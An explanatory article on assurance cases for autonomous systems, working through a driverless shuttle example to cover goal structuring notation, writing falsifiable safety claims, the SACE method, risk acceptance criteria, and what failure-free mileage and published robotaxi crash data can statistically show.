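# Scope of assurance cases for autonomous systems: what technical evidence can and cannot establish

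## What an assurance case is and which decisions it informs

A company has built a driverless shuttle for a short public route and has written an assurance case, which is an argument, supported by test results and engineering records, that the vehicle is safe there. Whether the shuttle may and should carry passengers tomorrow depends on whether the argument holds up, whether the vehicle meets the official requirements, whether the law permits the service, and whether the people and equipment are ready to run it.

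An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. If the property is safety, it is usually called a safety case. Usage varies somewhat. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, reserves "safety case" for the argument together with all the documents it cites, so someone who asks a developer for the safety case should check whether they will get the argument alone or the documents as well. In either sense, the case provides confidence. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence laboratory, states that assurance does not guarantee safety or anything else.

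Almost every assurance case for a vehicle uses the terms automated driving system (ADS) and operational design domain (ODD). The shuttle's ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, without a human driver, within set conditions. Its ODD is that set of conditions. SAE J3016, an engineering society's vocabulary for driving automation, gives the standard definition of an ODD, which covers environment, geography, time of day and any traffic that must be present or absent. DGITM's *Vehicles and automated transport systems* (2022), a French transport ministry paper, repeats this definition.

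Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have applied all safety measures. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes how designers following the machinery standard ISO 12100 first remove hazards, then add protective devices, such as a light barrier that triggers a shutdown, and finally tell users about the remaining risk. Road-vehicle standards define safety in terms of residual risk. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) requires the "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that residual risk is below what society is assumed to accept. This covers hazards from broken parts and from parts that work as built but aren't good enough, such as a camera that cannot pick out a cyclist against a low sun.

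A safety management system is a company's set of audited processes for finding, controlling and monitoring risk over a product's life. The European Union requires manufacturers of automated driving systems to have one.

### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The top claim is the one that the whole case exists to justify. Evidence is a record that someone else can inspect, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence, through lower claims, to the top claim. Context defines the scope within which a claim holds. An assumption is a statement that the author relies on without supporting it.

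Many authors draw all this as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN), where claims are "goals" in rectangles, items of evidence are "solutions" in circles, and arrows show what supports what. A fragment of the shuttle's case might have five nodes:

- Goal G1: the shuttle stops short of any pedestrian standing in its lane.
- Context C1: the ODD for the route.
- Assumption A1: staff clean the sensors before each day's service.
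- Goal G2: the ADS detects any pedestrian in its lane from further away than its stopping distance.
- Solution Sn1: the report on track tests with pedestrian dummies.

Sn1 supports G2, and G2 supports G1. C1 and A1 are attached to G1 and apply to everything beneath it. Under the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group (part of Britain's professional network for safety-critical systems), an arrow from G1 down to G2 represents the claim that G2 being true is sufficient for G1 to be true. That claim is false here, because a shuttle can detect a pedestrian in good time and still hit them if the brakes fail, and none of the five nodes mentions brakes. A reviewer can spot this gap in the fragment in a minute and ask for a third goal about braking, but could easily miss it in forty pages of prose.

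A1 is an assumption of use, which is a condition that the argument relies on and that someone other than its author must keep true. The developer wrote A1, but someone else will have to do the early-morning cleaning at the depot.

The notation also includes strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and justifications, which give the reasons for choices. The worked example in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses the strategy of addressing hazards one at a time, with a sub-goal of eliminating each. The whole argument then depends on the assumption that the engineers have identified all the hazards. Safety arguments commonly take this form, and that assumption is usually their weakest part.

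GSN forbids loops, so a claim cannot end up supporting itself, but it otherwise offers little protection against a bad argument. The Working Group notes that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, has the same limit. It specifies a minimum structure and contents but places no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a worthless case can conform to it.

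The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists the decisions an assurance case should inform, from accepting the basic concept, through deploying and changing the system, to retiring it. Customers and regulators use the case for their own decisions. The Working Group also wants the case to record known deficiencies and the limits of its validity, which may be the most useful parts for anyone who has to act on it.

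Companies along the supply chain need different top claims. According to Adler and Klaes, a component supplier claims some safety property of the component, the manufacturer claims acceptable safety for the intended use, and the operating company claims acceptable safety for the actual use. For the shuttle, one case could cover a pedestrian sensor, another the vehicle on routes of a certain kind, and a third this service on this street.

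### Where safety cases came from

After 204 miners suffocated behind a single blocked shaft at Hartley Colliery in 1862, new British law required every seam in a mine to have at least two outlets. As Lord Cullen pointed out in *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), this imposed one specific duty on every mine, which suited an accident with one obvious remedy. Major accidents in modern plants tend to come from several factors coinciding, and the next one is unlikely to repeat the last. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works at Flixborough killed 28 people on the site, and a toxic release at Seveso in Italy followed two years later. British regulations of 1984 then required manufacturers using certain dangerous substances to show that they had identified their major hazards and had adequate controls. Nuclear plants already had a longer history of safety cases, according to Wilkinson's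 *Safety Cases* (2002). Offshore oil and gas adopted them later, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Cullen led the public inquiry, and the safety case regulations he recommended took effect in May 1993, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In the same period, researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), drawing on Stephen Toulmin's work on the structure of arguments.

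Those industries had operators in control rooms who could notice a problem and shut the system down. Rules for road vehicles likewise assumed a human driver. In June 2026, a UN forum amended roughly 90 vehicle regulations so that they would still apply to automated vehicles, including ones without driver controls, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, reports on an earlier review of 81 federal standards to find out how they apply to such vehicles and where manufacturers might struggle to show conformity.

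A human driver takes over when something breaks. A driverless vehicle has to replace that safety mechanism, which is harder than rewording a rule about steering wheels. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies where this problem came up repeatedly. Participants wanted assurance cases for autonomous robots to specify how the machine handles a failure with nobody to intervene, and to address outside factors, such as trespassers, that human-operated systems often manage better.

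Software makes the gap wider. Machinery standards grade each safety function by a safety integrity level (SIL) and prescribe engineering measures for each level, on the assumption that programmers wrote the software line by line. Adler and Klaes argue that machine learning doesn't fit this scheme. The target at SIL 4 is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of trained models on common classification tasks, as of 2022, at between one in ten and one in a thousand. The comparison is awkward because the standards apply the numerical targets to random hardware faults and set none for software. They propose that the developer argue, case by case, that the measures chosen for a system are enough, instead of relying on a table of approved measures. That is a good reason to want an assurance case for the shuttle, but it also makes the quality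 of the argument much more important than when a developer could point to a table.

### Four judgements that people run together

"Is it approved?" can mean any of four things. The table sets them out for the shuttle.

| | Technical assurance | Certification | Legal authorisation | Operational readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Do the argument and evidence justify the claim that the shuttle is safe in the stated conditions? | Does the vehicle or its maker meet the named requirements? | Does the law allow this operator to run this service here? | Are the people, procedures, support and equipment that the safety argument assumes in place? |
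| Who answers | The developer, then independent reviewers | A public authority or, under some laws, the manufacturer | A body with legal power to grant permission | The company that runs the service |
| On what basis | Claims, evidence and stated assumptions | Tests, documents and audits against the requirements | Legislation and the application made under it | Checks against the assumptions of use |
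| Resulting document | Assurance case, often with a summary report | Certificate or approval | Licence or permit | Signed release to service |
| How it ends | A change or a new finding breaks the argument | The issuer withdraws it, or the design changes beyond its scope | It expires, or the body suspends or revokes it | Something the service needs is missing |

A certificate or permit normally stays in force until it expires or someone acts. An assurance case can stop holding without any formal notice, for example when an engineer finds that the test dummies were easier to detect than real pedestrians. A service can stop being ready because one person is ill. These two judgements, on the assurance case and on readiness, are the closest to physical safety, yet either can lapse while the certificate and permit remain in force.

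"Certification" means different things in the United States and Europe. In the United States, a manufacturer certifies its own vehicle by declaring that it meets the federal standards, so an American statement that a shuttle is certified doesn't imply that any outside body has examined it. In Europe, a public authority examines the design and approves it, which is called type approval. The treaties follow the same divide. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in a 1958 agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals, while the United States, Canada and China are outside it and belong to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition.

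The four judgements inform one another. European type approval, for example, requires manufacturers to document that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks, which is close to asking for a safety case. Sometimes the law combines two of the judgements. British offshore operators must submit a safety case to the regulator for acceptance, as HSE sets out, and Cullen notes that under the 1992 regulations the activity was unlawful until the case was accepted. By accepting the case, the regulator both judged the argument and removed a legal bar to operation. People who learned about safety cases offshore may expect the same on the road, where different bodies can make the two decisions.

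### How one can hold while another fails

A system can have a good safety argument and no route to certification. Adler and Klaes worry that a machine whose safety functions use machine learning might stay off the European market, even if it would make work safer, because the standards contain no requirements for it to comply with. The shuttle's developer could have excellent evidence about its pedestrian detector and find no listed requirement that the evidence satisfies.

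The reverse is probably the more dangerous mistake. A certificate covers the listed requirements and the design, but not the particular streets where passengers ride. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) proposes a separate term for the actual operating conditions, the "target operating domain", because they may not match the ODD. Suppose the shuttle's certificate rests on an ODD with marked crossings, but the actual route passes a school where children run out between parked vans. The certificate is valid, but the claim that the service is safe has no support. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* similarly welcomes the new UN rules on automated driving but does not treat them as the definitive validation of the technology.

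Certification and permission to operate can be separate decisions. Type approval allows a manufacturer to sell vehicles of a given design, but a shuttle operator may still need a permit to carry passengers, as in the British and Californian schemes.

An activity can also be lawful while the argument for its safety is still unsettled. Cullen explains that under the 1984 chemical industry regulations, the regulator never formally accepted a safety case but could keep demanding improvements until the information satisfied it. In the meantime, a plant could operate lawfully with a safety case that the regulator considered inadequate. If a shuttle company cites its permit as proof of safety, the strength of that inference depends entirely on what the permitting body examined.

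Assurance and readiness can differ for more ordinary reasons. Wilkinson, then a manager in the offshore safety section of an Australian government department, wrote that the safety case does not always match the reality on an installation. Some poor sites had cases that made conditions sound better than they were, and some well-run sites submitted cases that made conditions sound worse. The shuttle would have the first problem if assumption A1 failed because nobody cleaned the sensors this morning. The argument would then not apply to today's service, even if it was sound and the evidence was strong. The shuttle would have the second problem if careful depot staff kept the sensors spotless but the detection claim rested on too few tests.

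Finally, a valid permit does little to settle whether the shuttle should run on a particular day. If the service depends on two remote assistants and only one has turned up, the operator has good reason not to run it, even with permission. Wilkinson notes that once the regulator accepts a safety case, it is an offence to operate the facility in a way that departs from it. If the shuttle's permit carries a similar condition, running with one assistant would be a legal problem as well as a safety one.

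## Writing a claim that technical evidence can support

Suppose the shuttle company first drafts its top claim as "the shuttle is safe and road-legal". No test report can support this claim, because "road-legal" depends on certificates and permits that other people issue, and "safe" doesn't specify a place, period or level of risk to check. The company needs a narrower claim that evidence could show to be false.

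### Rewriting the claim step by step

The company should start by deleting "road-legal" from the claim, which leaves "the shuttle is safe". Part of the legal requirement can return lower in the argument, because engineers can test whether the shuttle stops at red lights.

The claim has to specify which system "the shuttle" refers to. The company plans to run 20 identical vehicles on one software release, called release 1.0 here. If the claim left out the version, the company could test release 1.0, install release 1.1 the week before opening, and keep citing the old results. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a newsletter article, warns that a good statistical record may not last if a software update introduces a major safety problem.

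The system also needs a boundary. *Defining system scope*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, states that the assurance process won't consider anything outside the system definition, and that responsibility for anything outside it lies elsewhere. The company could put the shuttle's remote assistance centre inside the boundary and produce evidence about its staff and phone lines, but it chooses to leave the centre outside and record an assumption about it.

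The next part of the claim is the task, which is carrying passengers between the stops. If the claim omitted the task, the company could support it with results from empty vehicles, where nobody stands in the aisle or holds a door open. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a paper from a motor-industry consortium, limits its claims to the intended usage, users and environments, plus reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the shuttle, misuse would include teenagers jumping in front of it to make it stop.

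The ODD is a mapped 12 km route, driven at no more than 30 km/h and only when there is no snow. If the claim omitted the ODD, test results from a dry summer would appear to cover winter driving too. Vague conditions are nearly as bad. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, rejects labels such as "indoor operation" because they leave out variables that directly affect risk. "Urban roads" is too vague for the same reason.

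The draft now reads "20 shuttles on release 1.0 are safe when carrying passengers on the mapped route, at up to 30 km/h, without snow", but "safe" still has no threshold. The company replaces it with a risk acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk it has chosen as acceptable. Its criterion is at most one injury collision per million kilometres.

The million kilometres is the exposure, without which "at most one injury collision" could refer to a day or a decade. If each vehicle drives 100 km a day, the fleet covers 730,000 km a year, so the limit allows about three injury collisions every four years. A city council might approve the rate without discussion but want to discuss the three collisions. The kilometres must also be driven in conditions that resemble those of the service, since driving past the school is easier at five in the morning than at half past eight.

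The claim also needs a confidence level. A company that had driven 50,000 km without injuring anyone could report a rate of zero, which would be accurate but nearly useless. A claim at 95% confidence requires results so favourable that they would occur no more than 5% of the time if the true rate were above the limit. The percentage describes the strength of the evidence, not the share of shuttles that are safe.

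The remaining parts of the claim are its assumptions of use and its exclusions. The company assumes that a remote assistant responds within 10 seconds whenever a shuttle asks for help. If the claim omitted this assumption, nobody would know they had to keep it true, and it can easily fail. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a line of stranded robotaxis in San Francisco, an incident attributed to a concert on a different street that overloaded the mobile phone network. A similar overload could cut off all 20 shuttles at once.

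Exclusions are harms that the claim doesn't cover. Koopman and Widen also report that San Francisco's fire department logged 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents hurt someone, but the delays created risk. A shuttle fleet could block fire engines every week, or brake so hard that passengers fall over, and still meet a limit on injury collisions. Unless the company openly excludes these harms, readers will assume that the claim covers them. Each excluded harm then needs its own claim or someone elsewhere who is responsible for it.

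The finished version is longer and much less quotable:

> In passenger service, the fleet of 20 shuttles on software release 1.0 has at most one injury collision per million kilometres, at 95% confidence. This claim applies only on the mapped 12 km route, at no more than 30 km/h, without snow, and provided that a remote assistant responds to each request for help within 10 seconds. It does not cover injuries without a collision, deliberate attacks, obstruction of emergency vehicles, or whether the service is lawful.

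Every phrase in the claim needs a definition, including "injury" and "snow". For example, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, set out to assure a computer model of British airspace used to train AI air traffic controllers. Their top claim is that the model has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", and they attach six definitions to it, one of which puts military and police flights out of scope. They chose accuracy and fidelity over safety because the model is currently for training and development. They don't yet claim to have assured it.

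### Defining the operating context with SACE

A driverless shuttle may be halfway along its route when snow starts, so "without snow" is only a real limit if something enforces it. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting the top claim into two separate arguments, one that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and one that it remains so outside it. For the shuttle, the second argument would have to show that the vehicle recognises snow and takes its passengers somewhere they can safely get off.

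Koopman and Widen go further and would remove the operating environment from the definition of a safety case, because they think safety has to hold wherever the vehicle ends up. Splitting the claim seems to answer most of their objection, provided the author writes the second half. It also discourages authors from shrinking the ODD until the claim is true and then saying nothing about what happens at its edge.

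SACE, developed at the University of York, has eight stages, each with a template for part of the argument. The first stage defines the operating context through four activities.

1. The developer lists what the system does by itself and what it shares with people. SACE gives the example of an office delivery robot that relies on a person to load packages safely. The shuttle might drive itself but need a remote assistant's permission to pass a parked lorry.
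2. The developer writes an operational domain model (ODM), which is SACE's general term for what road-vehicle engineers call the ODD, and checks that its scope and level of detail are right.
3. The developer describes operating scenarios within the ODM. A scenario is a sequence of events, such as a child stepping out between two parked vans while a cyclist overtakes the shuttle.
4. The developer uses the results to argue that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation.

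Choosing the level of detail in the second activity is hard. An ODM that lists only "doors" leaves out the fact that lidar, which senses distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent one. SACE's example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area needs "children" and "adults" as separate elements, since "people" could hide differences that affect safety. But the number of combinations grows quickly as detail is added. Ten features with five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, too many to analyse one by one.

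Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. The dangerous scenarios are those within the ODM that nobody has identified, because nobody has designed a response to them. They recommend having a range of experienced people review the scenarios, using simulations to help those reviewers understand them, and comparing them with data from systems already in operation.

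This makes "completely" in the fourth activity hard to justify for a public road. A reviewer will probably learn more by asking how the developer looked for missing scenarios and how often new ones still appear. If last month's driving produced a dozen unlisted scenarios, the list is far from complete.

SACE covers only work done before deployment, and it considers one system at a time without explicitly addressing groups of systems that work together. The shuttle company therefore has to add fleet-wide hazards, such as 20 vehicles with the same software flaw or a queue of stranded shuttles blocking a junction. SACE also relies on a definition of "sufficiently safe" that has to come from elsewhere.

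### Choosing how much risk is acceptable

Suppose the shuttle's true rate is 0.8 injury collisions per million kilometres. Evidence can show that the fleet meets its limit, but not whether the limit should have been 1, 0.1 or 5. Setting the limit means deciding how much risk some people may impose on others, and for what benefit.

European rules require the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria. But *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) points out that ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for electronic faults, never states the criteria behind its requirements. It prescribes measures that engineers understand to reduce risk enough. That worked for driver assistance, where a person could overrule the system and so provided a reference for acceptable risk. The paper treats the acceptable level of risk for automated driving as something for society to negotiate,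 and leaves it outside its method.

In practice, the company that profits from the shuttle may also propose the limit on how often it can injure people. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) discusses questions from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about such arrangements, including whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure to risk and whether those people have a say. The shuttle company benefits from exposing pedestrians on the route to risk, and those pedestrians probably have no say. The assurance case should therefore record who chose the limit of one injury collision per million kilometres, on what basis, and who agreed to it.

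Four criteria come up repeatedly, and each leaves something for people to decide.

| Criterion | What the residual risk must satisfy | What people still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of unreasonable risk | It is below what society is taken to accept | What society accepts, and who speaks for it |
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | How to value an avoided injury, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable |
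| Positive risk balance | It is lower than with comparable human drivers | Which drivers, roads and injuries to compare |
| Careful and competent driver | It is no higher than with a driver of that standard | What such a driver would have done |

ALARP, which comes from British health and safety law, can require more than a fixed limit does. If a cheap extra sensor would prevent half of the remaining pedestrian injuries, the shuttle company would have to fit it even if the fleet already met its limit. But a risk may be as low as anyone can reasonably get it and still be too high, so ALARP works best alongside an upper limit.

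The result of a positive risk balance depends heavily on the comparison, even though it sounds the most objective of the four. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends a target based on comparable loss rates for the ODD, and warns against just using a national fatality rate. National figures include motorways, icy nights and drunk drivers. A shuttle that never exceeds 30 km/h and never runs in snow should beat them easily, so beating them would prove very little. The fair comparison is with human-driven minibuses on the same 12 km, for which there may be hardly any data.

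The careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers. It is also harder to quantify, because accident statistics don't record which drivers were careful and competent. Engineers mostly have to apply it one situation at a time, by asking whether such a driver would have braked soon enough.

Regulations mix these criteria. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compared UN, EU, German and British rules and found that none of them properly defines safety or risk. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping and the EU regulation on fully automated vehicles do define "unreasonable" risk, as risk higher than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. Under that definition, the first criterion in the table becomes the same as the fourth. The EU text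 ties the acceptance criteria to the ODD, but the UN text doesn't. Britain's 2024 Act also uses careful and competent drivers as its benchmark.

The German rules are the most confusing. One passage says automated vehicles must not endanger life and limb, which nobody could guarantee for any vehicle. A second allows the level of risk typical of local traffic, and a third requires evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the absolute requirements, taken literally, would prohibit automated vehicles. A developer writing a case for Germany should specify which passage each claim is meant to satisfy.

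All four criteria can miss an increase in harm to one group if the author applies them only to a total. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. Suppose that minibuses on the shuttle's route injured ten people, two of them pedestrians, and that the shuttles then injured five people over the same distance, four of them pedestrians. The balance of risk is clearly positive, but pedestrians, who may never ride the shuttle, are twice as likely to get hurt. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) lists this transfer of risk among the reasons why "safer than a human driver" is an inadequate test.

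They propose treating safety as a set of constraints, of which a limit on total risk is only one. The shuttle could have a separate limit on pedestrian injuries, for example, which would need its own evidence. Nolte and colleagues share the concern but doubt that it requires new definitions, since existing definitions of risk already allow for broader kinds of harm. Either way, the shuttle's claim, as worded above, would permit the shift from passengers to pedestrians, so the company should either add a second limit or admit that the claim covers only the total.

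### How much belongs in the case

The finished claim does not cover whether the service is lawful, and it relies on assumptions about the remote assistants. Engineers disagree about whether an assurance case should be that narrow.

An autonomous systems working group in Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SASWG, 2022) published safety objectives that deliberately include very little on legal requirements and omit organisational matters such as staff competence. Its *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) keeps the same limits. The group reasons that a company's safety management system can deal with those matters, that guidance on general safety engineering already exists, and that certification details vary by industry. Reviewers are also more likely to be competent to judge all of a narrow case, since an expert in pedestrian detection, for example, has no special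 insight into licensing law.

Supporters of a broad case reply that the narrow boundary separates things that depend on each other. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, note that human oversight can fail because staff don't feel able to disagree with the machine, so a fault in workplace culture can disable a safety measure that looks sound on the engineering diagram. The shuttle's 10-second response similarly depends on how many assistants the operator employs. Law and safety can also conflict. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical vehicle that reduces rear-end collisions by rolling through stop signs. People would probably still call it unreasonably risky, since it breaks traffic law by design.

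The broader proposals differ in how much they include. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) presents a template called PRAISE, whose top claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Ethically acceptable here means that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. In the paper's example of a robo-taxi service, the argument fails if pedestrians bear risk and get no benefit, or if taxi drivers lose their work without compensation. The BIG argument puts PRAISE at the top, with a SACE argument about the system beneath it and arguments about individual AI models beneath that.

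According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment as losses, and it requires developers to track safety indicators and feed experience from the road back into engineering. Only an organisation can do this tracking and feedback, so a case that follows the standard can't be purely about the vehicle. The standard also leaves it to whoever writes the case to define what "safe" means, which makes the choice of criterion even more important.

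The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance method permits a broad case, including claims about fairness or explainability. Keane and colleagues used it to support a narrow claim about their airspace model and left out the parts of the aviation guidance on ethics, security and safety.

The two sides are closer than they appear. SACE, which excludes legal and ethical matters, is a component of BIG. PRAISE, though broad, leaves responsibility and its legal complications to a separate argument that someone would have to write and connect later. Neither side thinks braking tests can show that a service is lawful. They disagree about whether one top claim should sit above everything.

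Each approach can lead its author to claim too much. Readers of a narrow case may take "the vehicle meets its collision limit" to mean "the service is safe". MISRA points out that no single organisation is responsible for ensuring that all the parts of road transport work together, and that the overall claim can fail even when every party has met its own claim. A narrow case should therefore state its exclusions in the claim itself, where people will read them, and document what the argument assumes about everyone else. Its author should also check that the safety management system exists, because SASWG's division of labour depends on one and a new shuttle company may not have it yet.

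In a broad case, strong evidence for one part can make the other parts look better supported than they are. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure psychological harm and how much of it is tolerable. In GSN, a claim about braking that rests on thousands of tests looks the same as a claim about fairness that rests on two public meetings, so the case's author should label the kind of support behind each claim. The case can include a permit as evidence that a named body granted permission on a given date under given conditions, but it shouldn't use test results to argue for any further legal claim.

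If the shuttle company wants a broad case, it should keep the injury-collision claim as a separate module. The company then can't use a good collision record to settle an argument about taxi drivers' jobs, and it doesn't have to revisit the braking tests when people disagree about jobs.

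## What failure-free testing and operation can show

The most direct evidence for the shuttle's claim would be a long distance driven without an injury collision. The company's limit is one injury collision per million kilometres, and showing at 95% confidence that the shuttle meets it would take about three million kilometres without one.

Suppose injury collisions happen independently and at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). If the rate is λ per kilometre, the chance of none in n kilometres is e^(-λn). A fleet exactly at the limit of one injury collision per million kilometres would have a 37% chance of completing its first million kilometres without one, a 14% chance of completing two million, and a 5% chance of completing three million. A million kilometres without an injury collision is therefore weak evidence that a fleet meets the limit, because a fleet slightly worse than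 the limit would manage it more than a third of the time.

To find what a clean record supports, the company sets e^(-λn) equal to 1 - C, where C is the confidence it wants, and solves for the rate:

λ = -ln(1 - C) / n

Any failure rate above the bound would have produced a failure-free record with probability less than 1 - C, so the company can rule it out at confidence C. The bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence, because -ln(0.05) is 2.996, and about 4.6/n at 99%.

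For the trial, suppose the company runs each of its 20 shuttles for 150 km a day, 1.5 times their daily distance in service. The fleet covers 3,000 km a day and needs about 1,000 days to reach 3.0 million km. But if the company replaces its software every 90 days, each release gathers only 270,000 km. Driving that distance without an injury collision supports a rate of about one per 90,000 km, which is eleven times the limit. The same arithmetic applies to mileage thresholds in permit rules, such as California's. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury collision would support a rate of only one per 17,000 miles.

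Vehicles that meet the limit can also fail the test. If the shuttles' true rate were 0.8 per million kilometres, they would meet the limit but have only a 9% chance of completing 3.0 million km without an injury collision. They would need a rate one-tenth of the limit to have a 74% chance of passing. A company that expects to pass a zero-failure test therefore needs a vehicle much safer than its claim requires.

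### What one collision does to the bound

One injury collision in 3.0 million km raises the 95% bound from 1.0 to about 1.6 per million kilometres. It doesn't disprove the claim, which allows for some collisions. The table shows the total distance needed to support the original limit.

| Injury collisions in the trial | Distance needed at 95% confidence | Days at 3,000 km a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km | 1,000 |
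| 1 | 4.7 million km | 1,580 |
| 2 | 6.3 million km | 2,100 |
| 3 | 7.8 million km | 2,580 |

These distances are valid only if the company chooses one before testing starts. Suppose it plans to stop at 3.0 million km if the record is clean and otherwise continue to 4.7 million. A bad fleet then has two chances to pass. A fleet exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is about 92% rather than 95%. A reviewer should ask to see the dated stopping rule.

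In practice the company would probably respond to a collision by changing the software. That is the right response, but the company would then have accumulated its collision-free kilometres on a release it no longer uses.

### Harms too rare to test for

Deaths are far rarer than injuries, at about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in America in 2013. In a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock used essentially the formula above to show that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than twelve years to cover that distance, and the shuttle fleet would take about 400 years. When the report came out, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

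Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would take even more driving, about 5 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind for using the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million mile figure, which assumes no deaths.

Some systems have to be so reliable that demonstrating it through failure-free operation alone would take an infeasible amount of testing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, made the general argument in the early 1990s. Such a requirement is usually called "ultra-high reliability". Suppose a control system may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Supporting that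 at 95% confidence requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which a thousand copies running continuously would need more than 300 years to accumulate.

A clean record also doesn't justify much optimism about a longer period of operation. Suppose someone starts by giving every possible failure rate equal weight, then sees n kilometres without a failure. They should put the chance of another n failure-free kilometres at only one half. To be confident about a billion hours of operation, they need either many times that much failure-free experience or a good reason from outside the test to expect very few failures.

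Developers have responded in several ways to having few crashes to count. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing in scenarios that make dangerous events more frequent. Other developers count more common events, usually disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the vehicle hands back control.

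Disengagements are useful for finding faults, but Zhao and colleagues explain why their rate is a poor measure of safety. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a real danger may pass without either the driver or the vehicle noticing. Better software can make drivers slower to intervene because they trust it more. The latest update may also have made the vehicle less safe, which a falling trend won't show until something fails. A company that has to report its disengagements also has an incentive to reduce the count, even if that doesn't make the vehicle safer.

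### What driverless fleets have shown so far

The published record is much longer than it was in 2016, but almost all of it comes from one company. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

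IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also produced the most useful independent comparison. Until June 2025, companies had to report to the federal government even minor scrapes that most human drivers would never report to anyone, so raw counts from before then make automated vehicles look worse than they are. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles accounted for 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. The study compared them with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate.

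Waymo's own comparison includes later miles and a fifth city, Atlanta. It uses human crash rates from the counties where Waymo operates, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human rate for all injury crashes because about a third go unreported. The table gives rates per million miles. The intervals for Waymo's rates come from its crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

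| Type of crash | Driverless | Human | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Injury (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

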